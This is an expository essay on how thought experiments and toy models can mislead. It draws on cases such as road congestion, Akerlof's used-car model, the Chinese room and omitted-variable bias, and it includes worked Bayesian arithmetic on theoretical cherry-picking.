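# Why thought experiments and toy models that feel right can mislead

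## Thought experiments, toy models and the step from model to world

A thought experiment is an imagined situation whose outcome someone judges in the mind and uses to support or attack a claim. A toy model is a very simple, strongly idealized model of something real that includes few causal factors. Physicists, economists, biologists and philosophers use both to reach conclusions about the world without making new observations. The real phenomenon they want to understand is the target, and the causes that produce it, together with their interactions, are the mechanism. Either method can lead to a conclusion that seems right while leaving out part of the mechanism, and people who like the conclusion may never look for the missing part. How often and in what ways this happens is a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and its grounds, and much of the evidence comes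 from psychology and the history of science.

### Imagined cases and very simple models

In one of the earliest well-known thought experiments, the Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there is no edge at that point. If it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge stopped it, and that something takes up space. Lucretius concluded that space has no edge and must therefore be infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses the spear to illustrate both the usual procedure (picture a situation, let it run, see what happens, draw a conclusion) and how it can fail. Lucretius had assumed, without noticing, that anything without an edge is infinite. But a circle has no edge and its length is finite, and the same could be true of the volume of three-dimensional space.

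A reader's sense that the spear must either fly on or bounce back is an intuition, a quick judgement that seems true and comes without conscious reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuition.

Toy models serve a similar purpose, using equations, rules or a computer program. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe them as strongly idealized models that include a small number of causal factors and refer to a target phenomenon in the world. The word "toy" is not pejorative. There is no sharp boundary between toy models and other models, since models vary by degrees in how simple they are and, separately, in how far they depart from the truth. A climate model with hundreds of interacting parts is far from simple but may still be heavily idealized.

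An idealization is a deliberate departure from the truth in a model. In Aristotelian idealization, modellers leave a factor out. A model of a pendulum omits the colour of the bob, and a model of the Earth's orbit may omit the other planets. In Galilean idealization, they keep a factor but distort it, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless or an economist treats buyers as perfectly rational. The name comes from Galileo's way of simplifying problems that were too hard to tackle whole. Many models contain both kinds. The standard model of the solar system leaves out almost every property of the planets except their mass and motion, and it represents them as perfect spheres.

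Whether an omission matters depends on the target, the system being modelled. A model of a pendulum can leave out the colour of the bob because colour doesn't affect the swing, but a model of the Earth's orbit that leaves out Jupiter ignores a real pull on the Earth. An omitted input is a factor that affects the target but that the modeller has left out or silently held fixed. Identifying one requires knowledge of the target, because the model's equations don't show which omissions are harmless.

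A distorted model can be a safe guide under a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* attributes to the philosopher Ronald Laymon. The closer a real system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to that of the ideal system. If a puck moves more and more like the frictionless puck as the ice gets smoother, a physicist can study the frictionless case and apply the result to real pucks. For some systems the condition fails because their behaviour at the limit differs from their behaviour before they reach it, and the ideal case is then a poor guide to real ones.

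Modellers can spot such trouble much more easily when they have a trusted theory. Reutlinger and colleagues therefore divide toy models into embedded and autonomous ones. An embedded toy model belongs to a well-confirmed general theory. Their example contains only the Sun and one planet, and Newton's laws give the planet an elliptical orbit with the Sun at one focus. The model is false of the real solar system, but physicists know what they left out, and they can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and the moons and calculate a better orbit. De-idealization means putting an omitted or distorted factor back into a model to see whether the conclusion still holds.

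An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Another comes from econophysics, which applies the mathematics of physics to economic questions. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko model an economy of people whose only property is an amount of money. The modeller picks two people at random, with amounts *a* and *b*, pools their money, draws a random fraction *e* between 0 and 1, and gives *e*(*a* + *b*) to one and the rest to the other. The modeller repeats this many times, keeping the number of people and the total amount of money fixed. The resulting spread of incomes shares important features with the spread in many real economies. Yet real people save, have expectations, and deal in groups as well as in pairs, and economists have no confirmed general theory for working out how much each of these facts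 should change the outcome. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model supplies a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about, without evidence that it did come about that way.

### Set-up, result and transfer

Arguments from imagined cases and arguments from toy models have the same three parts. The first is the set-up, in which someone describes a situation or writes down assumptions. The second is the result inside the model, which the author works out by calculation, by simulation or by imagining what would happen. The third is the transfer step, the inference from "this holds in the model" to "this holds in the world". El Skaf and Stuart (2025), in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, describe a similar sequence of construction, unfolding and interpretation, and suggest it as a reason for analysing the two together. They also note that modellers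 usually extrapolate a specific claim from the model to a target, whereas many scientific thought experiments end in an apparent inconsistency.

A toy model can have a sound set-up and a correct result, yet the result may not hold in the real world. In a simple model of a crowded motorway, a fixed number of cars use the road each day and the government adds lanes. Each lane then carries fewer cars, so traffic moves faster. If total lane length grows by 10 per cent, traffic per lane falls by about 9 per cent. The assumptions are consistent, the arithmetic is right, and most people who have sat in a traffic jam find the conclusion obvious.

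In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) studied driving in 228 metropolitan areas of the United States, using data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. On interstate highways, the distance people drove rose in proportion to the length of lanes, so 10 per cent more road went with about 10 per cent more driving. This correlation alone would not show that roads cause traffic, because planners may build roads where they see traffic growing, or to prop up declining cities. Duranton and Turner therefore also predicted each city's stock of highways from much older routes and plans, using the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railway lines of 1898 and an early plan of the interstate network. The results supported the view that roads cause traffic. Strong Towns, an advocacy group, lists later studies with much the same finding for 545 European cities and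 for Japan in its summary, *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*.

At any given volume of traffic, extra lanes make driving quicker. People respond by driving more, until congestion makes trips so slow that additional driving isn't worth the time. Duranton and Turner traced the extra traffic to current residents, commercial vehicles and people moving into well-connected cities. Surprisingly little of it came from other roads.

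The simple model went wrong by leaving out how drivers respond to new lanes, as a line of algebra shows. Let *R* be the length of lanes and *Q* the total distance driven, and suppose that *Q* grows in proportion to *R* raised to some power *k*. Traffic per lane is *Q* divided by *R*, so it varies as *R* to the power *k* − 1. The motorway argument amounts to setting *k* to 0. If *k* is 1, as the interstate data suggest, widening the road does not change traffic per lane. Estimates from earlier studies, mostly of smaller areas within one or a few states, were generally between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.5, a 10 per cent expansion lowers traffic per lane by a little under 5 per cent, about half the relief that the simple model predicts. The practical benefit of widening therefore depends on *k*, and because *k* does not appear in the set-up, rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. The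 simple model may be roughly right on the morning after the new lanes open, before anyone has changed their habits, so whether its conclusion transfers to the real road depends on which period a person wants to predict.

The motorway is an easy case because somebody could count the cars, but transfer is harder to judge when the claim concerns a cause that nobody has measured. The economist Robert Sugden examined a famous example, George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Sellers in the model know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. A buyer values any given car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and three quarters of *p* to a buyer.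 Because that is less than *p* at any price, nobody buys.

Akerlof's startling result about the used-car market follows strictly from his model's assumptions. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, argues that arguments of this form combine three claims, namely that a certain pattern occurs in the world, that certain causes operate there, and that those causes produce the pattern. The mathematics supports only the third claim, and only for the imaginary market. Akerlof offered no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do, and he took the large price gap between new and nearly new cars as common knowledge. Sugden admires the model and believes that it reveals something true, but he holds that only inductive inference can get from the model world to the real one. He thinks people can trust that inference more when the model describes a world that could believably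 have existed. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, he says that the assumptions must fit one another and what people already know about real causal processes. This standard is sensible, but it relies on readers' judgement, and readers who already agree with the conclusion may judge the model generously.

### Accepting a model for its conclusion

A thought experiment or toy model can mislead when someone accepts it because its conclusion already seems right, without checking whether the set-up contains what produces the effect in the world. If that person or someone else then cites the model as support for the conclusion, the original impression is counted twice, first as a reason to trust the model and again as the model's result. The conclusion may well be true, but the model has added nothing to the case for it, even though everyone involved feels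 better informed.

Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, has described the later part of this loop in his own field. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a "chameleon" if its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, reproduces a passage from an earlier version that describes how this happens. An economist, "Q", proves that X follows from certain assumptions. Colleagues shorten this to "Q shows that X", and soon some of them treat X as a plausible statement about the economy. When a sceptic objects to the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X is an empirical matter and deserves to be taken seriously until somebody refutes it. The burden of proof has then moved to the sceptic,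 though nobody has produced any evidence about the world.

Pfleiderer's remedy is for modellers to put their assumptions through a reality filter before anyone tests the model or bases policy on it. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, answer that economists should not reject such models in advance and should instead test them rigorously against data. They disagree about when and how to check a model, but neither side counts an appealing conclusion as a check. Pfleiderer also does not establish the first step of the loop, that people examine a model less carefully when they like its conclusion. This is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

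Two common uses of simple models avoid this problem because neither relies on an unchecked step from model to world. First, a toy model can suggest a hypothesis. The random-exchange model of incomes prompted researchers to build a version in which people save part of their money and trade only the rest, and that version matched the income data more closely. Nobody had to believe the original for it to be useful in this way. Second, a thought experiment can expose a contradiction. Galileo imagined a heavy ball tied to a light one and showed that, on Aristotle's account, the pair would have to fall both faster and slower than the heavy ball alone. The contradiction follows from the theory's own premises, so the imagined balls need not resemble real ones in every respect. In El Skaf's analysis, which El Skaf and Stuart summarize, revealing an inconsistency can give conclusive knowledge, but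 any resolution of it, such as a replacement theory, remains conjecture.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often people go further than this and what happens when they do. Philosophical argument can establish what an imagined case supports, and mathematics can prove that one extra input reverses a result, but neither gives a frequency. Case histories from physics and the social sciences show capable people making the error or avoiding it, but they are a poor basis for estimating a rate because historians tend to remember the striking ones. Experimenters can test whether agreement lowers scrutiny by varying how agreeable a conclusion is while keeping the quality of the argument the same, though extending the result to specialists at work is itself a step from model to world. Surveys of philosophical intuitions can show how far people agree about a case and whether irrelevant details sway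 them, but a unanimous judgement can still be wrong. Studies of researchers show how scientists choose and defend their models. Comparisons of models with outcomes come closest to giving an error rate, at least for models whose forecasts can be checked.

Practical checks on a single model include de-idealization, robustness analysis and sensitivity analysis. Robustness analysis tests whether a conclusion holds across models that share a core but differ in their other assumptions. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when the inputs change. Both analyses can miss an input that nobody thought to include. For example, a modeller could vary the number of cars and the number of lanes on the imaginary motorway and never discover that one depends on the other.

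## What an imagined case can show, and why liking its conclusion adds little

A person who runs a thought experiment makes no observations, yet physicists and philosophers have often formed new beliefs about the world this way. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how this could be possible, and each of their theories implies a different way of telling a good imagined case from a bad one.

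### Argument, insight or fallible instrument

*Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (Norton, 2002) argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, is an empiricist. He holds that people learn about the world only from experience, so pure thought can only rework what they already know. Experience enters a thought experiment through its premises, some explicit, such as a result from an accepted physical theory, and some tacit, such as the familiar fact that nobody has ever walked up to the edge of space. A thought experiment can therefore fail as any argument can, through a false premise or a bad inference. Its conclusion deserves only as much belief as the written-out argument would support.

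Norton tests theories of thought experiments on pairs of cases that lead to opposite results. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor. Suppose a rotor pushes down a mass *m* of air each second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. Doubling the radius quadruples the swept area, so at the same rate of rotation the rotor moves 4*m* of air each second. Halving the rate of rotation then halves both the speed of the air and the mass moved, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2, or *mv* again. Repeating these two steps without end leads to an infinitely large rotor that stands still and produces lift. But a motionless rotor produces no lift at any size, so starting with one and doubling its radius without end leads to an infinitely large rotor with no lift.

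On Norton's assumptions, lift is proportional to the square of the rotor's radius times the square of its rate of rotation. As the radius grows without limit and the rotation slows to zero, that product can approach any value, depending on how fast each changes. The phrase "an infinite rotor at rest" therefore doesn't determine the lift, and each storyteller had assumed an answer without saying so.

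Lucretius's spear also has a counterpart with the opposite conclusion. Aristotle argued that the universe could not be infinite, and Norton retells his argument with an endless pointer that starts parallel to an endless straight line and turns towards it. The pointer crosses the line at every angle above zero but not at zero, so there is no first angle at which they cross. Aristotle inferred that they could never cross and, since that is absurd, ruled out infinite space. His argument tacitly assumes that a crossing must have a first angle, which is false because there is no smallest number greater than zero.

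Writing out the argument exposes the fault in both pairs, which supports Norton's approach. He has since examined a famous imaginary engine containing a single molecule in the same way. He also says that supporters of almost every scientific theory, including some that were badly wrong, have had little trouble finding thought experiments in its favour. If he is right, the existence of a favourable thought experiment is weak evidence for a theory.

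James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks that a few thought experiments do more than rework old knowledge. His favourite is Galileo's pair of tied balls, which refutes Aristotle and then seems to show that all bodies fall alike. Brown points out that Galileo used no new data. The conclusion is not a truth of logic either. Things might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour, and Galileo's argument would not rule this out, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing. Brown concludes that Galileo perceived a law of nature with the mind's eye. He models this on Kurt Gödel's view that people have something like perception of mathematical objects. Brown believes that laws are also abstract objects, so people might perceive some of them too. He allows that this perception can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

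Norton claims that he can reconstruct every thought experiment as an argument. Brown answers that a reconstruction need not describe what convinced anyone. His example is a picture of a staircase of squares, which proves that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*²/2 + *n*/2. The textbook proof uses mathematical induction. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the picture, about half say yes and the other half insist that they see none.

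Brown may be right about the psychology, but Norton is more convincing on how to check a result. People know when their eyes are likely to fail them, for instance in weak light or with one eye covered. Norton objects that nobody has comparable knowledge about the perception of laws, so two people who "see" opposite results for the rotor cannot settle the matter by looking harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a partial defence of Brown: empiricists have no theory of when intuitions are reliable either, and drink or inattention presumably makes intuitions less reliable. That is fair, but it would not help anyone decide which result for the rotor is right. Brown's own remark about colour is the kind of check Norton recommends, because it reveals a premise in Galileo's argument, that the speed of fall depends on some quantity that adds up when bodies are joined.

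Roy Sorensen takes a more relaxed view in *Precis of Thought Experiments*, treating a thought experiment as a limiting case of a real one, in which the execution has dwindled to nothing. He argues that one can restate a thought experiment as a small set of propositions that are each plausible but cannot all be true. At least one must be rejected, but logic alone does not determine which. He updates an idea of the physicist Ernst Mach to explain why imagination should be reliable at all: early humans with a better feel for what could not happen were better at predicting nature and one another, so natural selection sharpened that feel. One would then expect it to work best on the sort of thing early humans dealt with, and less well on cases such as infinite rotors.

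Sorensen compares the thought experiment to a compass, which is simple and useful but goes wrong near magnets, near the North Pole, in mine shafts and when shaken. Experts use a compass together with other instruments. The comparison is a good one, except that nobody has a list of what disturbs the imagination as good as the long list navigators have for the compass.

Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is much harsher. In a 2010 book quoted in Fehige and Stuart's *Introduction* (2014), he writes that the made-up cases many philosophers favour are "not evidence at all" and merely reinforce existing prejudices. He accepts that a thought experiment can suggest a hypothesis or reveal a flaw in a theory, but he objects to offering an intuition as a reason to believe something. He thinks evidence should be reliable, repeatable, robust, shareable between observers and causally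 connected with the facts, and that the brain processes behind intuitions are poorly suited to meeting these standards. Michael Stuart wrote a rebuttal for the same journal issue, and Thagard replied that he stood by his position.

Thagard's verdict seems too sweeping for imagined cases about everyday objects, where a quick judgement may draw on years of handling such things. It is more convincing when nobody has experienced anything like the imagined case. Surveys have measured how much judgements about imagined cases vary between people and between wordings. An older worry is that a writer can steer the judgement by choosing what readers picture.

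### The Chinese room as an intuition pump

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he does not know. He matches the shapes using the rules and passes out other shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think a fluent speaker wrote the answers, yet Searle understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also just handles symbols according to rules, so he concludes that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

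Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" in his reply to Searle. He said he loved to use such devices himself. He thought they focus readers on the features the author considers important and keep them from getting lost in detail. But he complained that Searle had steered readers away from details that mattered. A program that could hold a real conversation and follow a joke would need memory, knowledge of the world and an ability to reason, all organized in an enormously complicated way. Searle did not deny this, but his story encourages readers to picture a man with some slips of paper. Dennett thought that anyone who managed to keep the whole structure in mind would no longer find it obvious that nothing in the room understood.

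If Dennett is right, readers leave out the complicated program when they imagine the result, even though the set-up includes it. Adleberg, in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, suggests a psychological reason they might do this. People who understand a system as a mechanism are unlikely to see it as an agent, and on one psychological theory they have to see it as an agent before they get the intuition that it is conscious. A description full of rules and slips of paper would then suppress the impression of a mind whether or not a mind was present. Adleberg's argument concerns consciousness, which is not quite the same as understanding Chinese, but it shows how an author could get readers to answer "no" without giving them a reason.

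To critics who said that the whole system understood Chinese even if the man did not, Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and work entirely in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also denied that his case rested on a trick of presentation. He argued that programs consist of formal rules for symbols, that minds have meanings, and that rules for symbols are not enough by themselves to produce meanings, so a program is not enough to produce a mind.

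Norton would ask for the argument in this form, which makes the disagreement easier to locate. Dennett and Searle disagree about whether rules for symbols could ever be enough for understanding. A reader who has another reason to accept Searle's premise doesn't need the room, but one who accepts it because of the room is still relying on the picture that Dennett distrusts. Having the man memorize the rules doesn't help, because he is even harder to imagine accurately than the room.

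Changing an incidental detail of a thought experiment is one way to find out how much its presentation contributes to its persuasiveness. Dennett did this to another famous case, Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived only among black, white and grey things. When Mary first sees a red tomato, most readers feel that she learns something, and Jackson inferred that there are facts about experience beyond the physical ones. In Dennett's version, somebody shows her a bright blue banana, and Mary protests that it is a trick, because she knows that bananas are yellow and knows what seeing yellow would do to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rates the two stories as about equally persuasive, though it notes that readers resist Dennett's conclusion more. That resistance is not evidence of a fault in his story. Together,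 the two stories show that few readers have a clear idea of what knowing every physical fact would involve.

### Credible worlds and possible explanations

Economists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about toy models. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden distinguishes several kinds of inductive inference from a model to the world. Suppose a modeller has shown that in the model a cause *F*, such as sellers knowing more than buyers, produces a pattern *R*, such as bad cars driving out good ones. If people find both in the world, they may infer that *F* causes *R* there, which is an explanation. If they find only *F*, they may predict *R*. If they find only *R*, they may infer that *F* is at work, which philosophers call abduction.

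Abduction is the riskiest of these, because most patterns could have more than one cause. It is also tempting, because the pattern is easy to see and the modeller has just provided a cause for it.

Sugden looks for something that could justify the inference from a model to the real world. He first considers John Stuart Mill's idea that social causes add together, as forces do in mechanics, so that each has the same effect whatever other causes are present. Sugden finds no good general argument for it. He also considers robustness, but an economist who varies a model and gets the same result each time has still learned only about models. He settles on similarity between the model's world and the real one, and compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as such people might. If the people in a model are brilliantly rational in one respect and follow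 crude rules of thumb in another, for no evident reason, he suspects that the author chose the assumptions to get a result decided beforehand.

In 2012 the philosopher Julian Reiss turned the difficulty into what he called the explanation paradox, which consists of three propositions:

- Economic models are false.
- Economic models nevertheless explain.
- Only true accounts can explain.

Julian Reiss's "The Explanation Paradox" considers three claims about economic models, which are that they are false, that they nevertheless explain, and that only true accounts can explain. Each claim is attractive on its own, but they cannot all be true. Reiss's example is Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition. In its simplest form, two firms choose where to stand along a line of customers, and each customer goes to the nearer firm. Either firm gains customers by moving towards its rival, so both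 end up side by side in the middle. Economists have used the model to explain why rival brands of cider taste alike and why two political parties sound alike. But no real market is a line with two firms on it, and the result breaks down when a third firm joins.

Sugden (2012), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, rejects the third proposition. He argues that a model explains when it generates a pattern like one in the world and people infer from the similar effects that the causes are similar too. In his view, credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and is only one way a model can resemble reality. He accepts that judgements of resemblance are partly subjective. Suppose economist A believes that most people choose rationally most of the time, while economist B believes that they rely on error-prone shortcuts. A model whose agents choose rationally will impress A more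 than B, and Sugden sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks that whether something counts as an explanation is ultimately a psychological matter.

Sugden's candour on this point shows where the reasoning can become circular. A's extra confidence in the result comes from what A believed before seeing the model, so A cannot cite the result as a new reason for those beliefs. Sugden's safeguard is a research community's record of discovering regularities that are unexpected but predictable. This is a real check on the community as a whole, but a community with a good record can still produce a bad model.

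Another way out of the paradox is to give up the second proposition for many models. On this reading, which Reutlinger and colleagues adopt for autonomous toy models, the model offers only a how-possibly explanation. Such an explanation can be valuable when somebody has claimed that something cannot happen. In the random-exchange model of incomes, for example, unequal incomes arise among people who do not differ in ability, which refutes the claim that unequal incomes require unequal ability.

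Sugden objects that economists surely do explain things in the end, and asks what mysterious extra ingredient could turn a possible explanation into an actual one. The ingredient is evidence about the model's real-world target, showing that the cause operates there with enough strength and that rival causes do not account for the pattern. Work on the model alone cannot supply this evidence, so until someone collects it, it is safer to read the model as showing only how the pattern could arise.

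### Unrealistic assumptions and theoretical cherry-picking

Many economists, following Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, would dismiss this worry about resemblance. According to a summary reproduced in Pragmatic Capitalism's *On the Misuse of Theoretical Models in Finance and Economics*, Friedman argued that people should judge a model by the accuracy of its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. In his illustration, an expert billiards player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry and the physics. He hasn't, but someone who assumes he has will predict his shots well.

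Friedman's defence has strengths. Every model contains falsehoods, so demanding realistic assumptions would rule them all out, and a long run of successful predictions is better evidence than a sense that the assumptions sound right. But the defence protects only models that have made predictions that could have failed. Sugden could find no testable hypothesis in Akerlof's paper, and the same is true of many admired models. A good record is also evidence only for the conditions in which the predictions were tested. If someone tilted the billiard table, a player who calculated each shot would adjust at once, but one who relied on practised habits would start to miss. Governments consult economic models largely because they are considering policies that would change the conditions. Mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014), a blog post on Pfleiderer's paper, says that how much assumptions matter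 depends on how people use a model, and that they matter more as the stakes rise.

Pfleiderer thinks one of the main reasons chameleon models persist is the idea that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions. He calls a piece of theory a "bookshelf model" if it may be instructive but is not ready to be applied to the world. It becomes a chameleon when someone uses it to draw conclusions about the real economy, defends it as only a theoretical exercise when its assumptions are challenged, and returns to the same conclusions once the challenger has gone.

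He also explains how such models arise, through what he calls theoretical cherry-picking. Just as a researcher can cherry-pick data by reporting only the observations that suit a claim, a theorist can choose whichever assumptions produce the desired result. A skilled theorist can find assumptions for nearly any result, so the existence of a model that implies X is little evidence for X. Pfleiderer therefore wants economists to apply his reality filter, which means checking a model's assumptions against what people already know about the economy. He does not want to wait for decisive tests, which in economics are often slow or impossible.

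People who like a result can apply the filter too generously, just as they can Sugden's standard of credibility. Readers could reduce that risk by assessing the assumptions before they look at the conclusion, but most papers make this hard because the abstract usually gives the conclusion.

### When a clear answer ends the search

An honest person can cherry-pick by accident, by revising a model whenever the result looks wrong and stopping when it looks right. *The seductions of clarity*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, offers a reason why people stop. Nobody has time to get to the bottom of everything, so people need a rough signal that they have thought enough about one matter and can turn to the next. Nguyen proposes that the feeling of clarity often serves as that signal, while confusion prompts them to keep thinking.

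The arrangement is sensible as long as the feeling accompanies real understanding, which usually helps people sort cases, see connections, and produce and share explanations. Nguyen worries that a system of thought can make people feel they have these abilities when they don't. He discusses conspiracy theories, in which every event has a ready explanation, and bureaucratic scores that reduce something complicated, such as the quality of life in a country, to one number. Someone who sets out to build such a system has an advantage over an honest inquirer, because they don't have to make it accurate.

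Nguyen does not discuss toy models, but they fit his description well. A model with two or three causes is easy to remember and explain, and its user can apply it to a new case within seconds. These qualities are good reasons to build simple models, but they also make a model feel clear whether or not it includes the causes that matter, even when nobody intends to deceive. Nguyen presents his central claim as a plausible hypothesis that would unify findings from several fields. Experimenters have studied feelings of insight more directly. The philosopher J. D. Trout advises scientists to ignore such feelings and look at predictions and tests. Nguyen replies that this advice suits long-term communal projects better than the daily decisions of people with limited time. Trout's advice seems right for published models, since they belong to those long-term projects.

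### What selection does to the evidence

Some arithmetic shows how much damage stopping at a welcome result can do. Let C be a conclusion that a reader already considers likely, with a probability of 0.7. A modeller writes down one model in advance and runs it. Suppose that such a model yields C with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.3 if C is false. These figures are invented, and they assume that the model has some connection with the facts. If it yields C, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

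0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 0.86.

The reader has learned something, and confidence in C should rise from 0.7 to 0.86.

The modeller might instead try up to five independent versions and report any success without mentioning the failures. If C is true, the chance that at least one version yields it is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997. If C is false, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A success was likely either way, so by the same formula the report raises the probability of C only from 0.7 to 0.74. With unlimited attempts, a success is certain whether or not C is true, so the probability stays at 0.7.

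| Versions the modeller may try | Chance of a success if C is true | Chance of a success if C is false | Probability of C after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

A reader who learned that one unreported version had failed before the next succeeded should give C a probability of 0.64, which is lower than the starting probability. After four such failures and one success, the probability should be 0.04.

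In practice, versions of a model usually share most of their assumptions, so they are not independent, and five near-copies count for little more than one attempt. That makes the loss smaller than in the table. But theorists pick assumptions that look likely to deliver the result rather than trying versions at random, which makes the loss larger. A model that lacks the mechanism may yield C just as often when C is false as when it is true, and then even a single model fixed in advance gives no evidence for C.

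If a model's assumptions imply a conclusion, they do so however many other sets of assumptions the theorist discarded first. If someone later shows that the assumptions are true of the world, the conclusion is true too, and how the theorist found the model no longer matters. Choosing a model for its conclusion misleads when the assumptions have no independent support and readers treat the result itself as the evidence.

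### Counting plausibility once

A defender of common sense could reasonably reply that a model with a plausible answer deserves more trust than one with an absurd answer. Physicists distrust the lifting rotor because it implies that a motionless rotor can hold up a helicopter, which they know is absurd, and they would be foolish to ignore that knowledge.

The reply is correct, and the same kind of arithmetic supports it. Suppose a reader gives a model an even chance of being sound. A sound model always returns the truth about C, and an unsound one answers yes or no at random with equal probability. C again has a prior probability of 0.7, and the reader treats its truth as independent of whether the model is sound. If the model returns C, the probability that it is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.58. If it had instead returned a claim with a prior probability of 0.05, the probability that it is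 sound would have fallen to 0.09. An absurd result is therefore much stronger evidence against a model than a plausible result is for it.

The same calculation raises C itself from 0.7 to about 0.88. That figure already accounts for how plausible C was and for how much its plausibility raised trust in the model. It would therefore be a mistake to count the same result again, on the grounds that a sensible answer makes the model more trustworthy and a more trustworthy model gives its answer more support. Putting the model's new figure of 0.58 back into the formula, with the same result as evidence, gives 0.90 for C, and a second round gives 0.92. Anyone who kept repeating this would become certain of both the model and the conclusion without learning anything new.

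Few people do this with explicit numbers, but a community can do it over several years if it accepts a model because the conclusion seems sensible and later treats the model as the standard reason to believe that conclusion. The remedy is evidence about the model that does not come from C. If independent tests had raised the probability that the model is sound from 0.5 to 0.9 before anyone saw its answer, that answer would justify raising the probability of C from 0.7 to 0.98. For Akerlof's market, someone would have to check whether owners of nearly new cars know more about them than buyers do.

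## How leaving out one input can change the answer

When readers doubt a model, they usually suspect that its author left something out. Every model leaves out almost everything, so this objection is weak on its own. Mathematics can make it precise by showing when a missing input changes the conclusion, and by how much.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose that an outcome *y* depends on two inputs, so that *y* = *f*(*x*, *z*), and that a modeller keeps *x* and drops *z*. Somebody then raises *x* by one small step. This changes *y* directly, by the amount it would change if *z* stayed where it was. If *z* also moves when *x* does, *y* changes again, by the movement in *z* multiplied by the effect of *z* on *y*. Adding the two changes gives

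total effect of *x* = direct effect of *x* + (effect of *z* on *y*) × (change of *z* with *x*).

In the notation of calculus, this is d*y*/d*x* = ∂*f*/∂*x* + (∂*f*/∂*z*) × (d*z*/d*x*).

A model without *z* contains only the direct effect of the change being studied. Its error is the effect of that change on *z* multiplied by the effect of *z* on the outcome, so the error is close to zero if either effect is. A model of a pendulum can leave out the colour of the bob because colour has no effect on the swing. The price of petrol affects how much people drive, but it doesn't change when one city widens a road, so a model of the widening's effect can usually leave it out.

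The motorway model fails because neither factor is small. When *k* is near 1, the extra driving that new lanes attract cancels their direct effect on traffic. An epidemic model leaves out a similar response if it holds people's contacts fixed while infections rise.

The formula can mislead when the direct effect depends on the level of *z*. Fertilizer might help a crop in a wet year and damage it in a dry one. Spreading fertilizer doesn't change the rainfall, so the product is zero, but a farmer who learned fertilizer's effect in wet years would still be wrong about its effect in a drought.

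### Omitted-variable bias

Researchers who estimate effects from data meet the same problem in another form. Suppose that pupils' exam marks follow the equation

*y* = *a* + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*z* + random error,

where *x* is a pupil's weekly hours of tutoring and *z* is the number of lessons the pupil misses each week. Pupils with more tutoring also tend to miss more lessons, so *z* = *c* + *dx* plus a remainder unrelated to *x*. A researcher who has no attendance records fits a straight line to marks and tutoring alone. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that the slope of this line will be *b*₁ + *b*₂*d*.

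Suppose an hour of tutoring raises a pupil's mark by 2, a missed lesson lowers it by 5, and pupils miss an average of 0.6 more lessons for each extra hour of tutoring. If a researcher fits a line to marks and tutoring hours but leaves out attendance, the slope is 2 + (−5 × 0.6) = −1. The line slopes downwards even though more tutoring means higher marks for pupils with the same attendance. With a larger sample, the researcher would estimate the −1 more precisely, but it would be no closer to 2. Statisticians call the difference between the two slopes omitted-variable bias.

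Whether the −1 is a mistake depends on why the tutored pupils miss lessons. If illness kept them away and the school arranged tutoring to help them catch up, an hour of tutoring adds 2 marks and the −1 is misleading. If the tutor takes pupils out of class, the tutoring causes the absences and −1 is its total effect. A head teacher who relied on the 2 would then repeat the motorway mistake. The two schools could produce identical data, so no calculation from the data alone can distinguish them.

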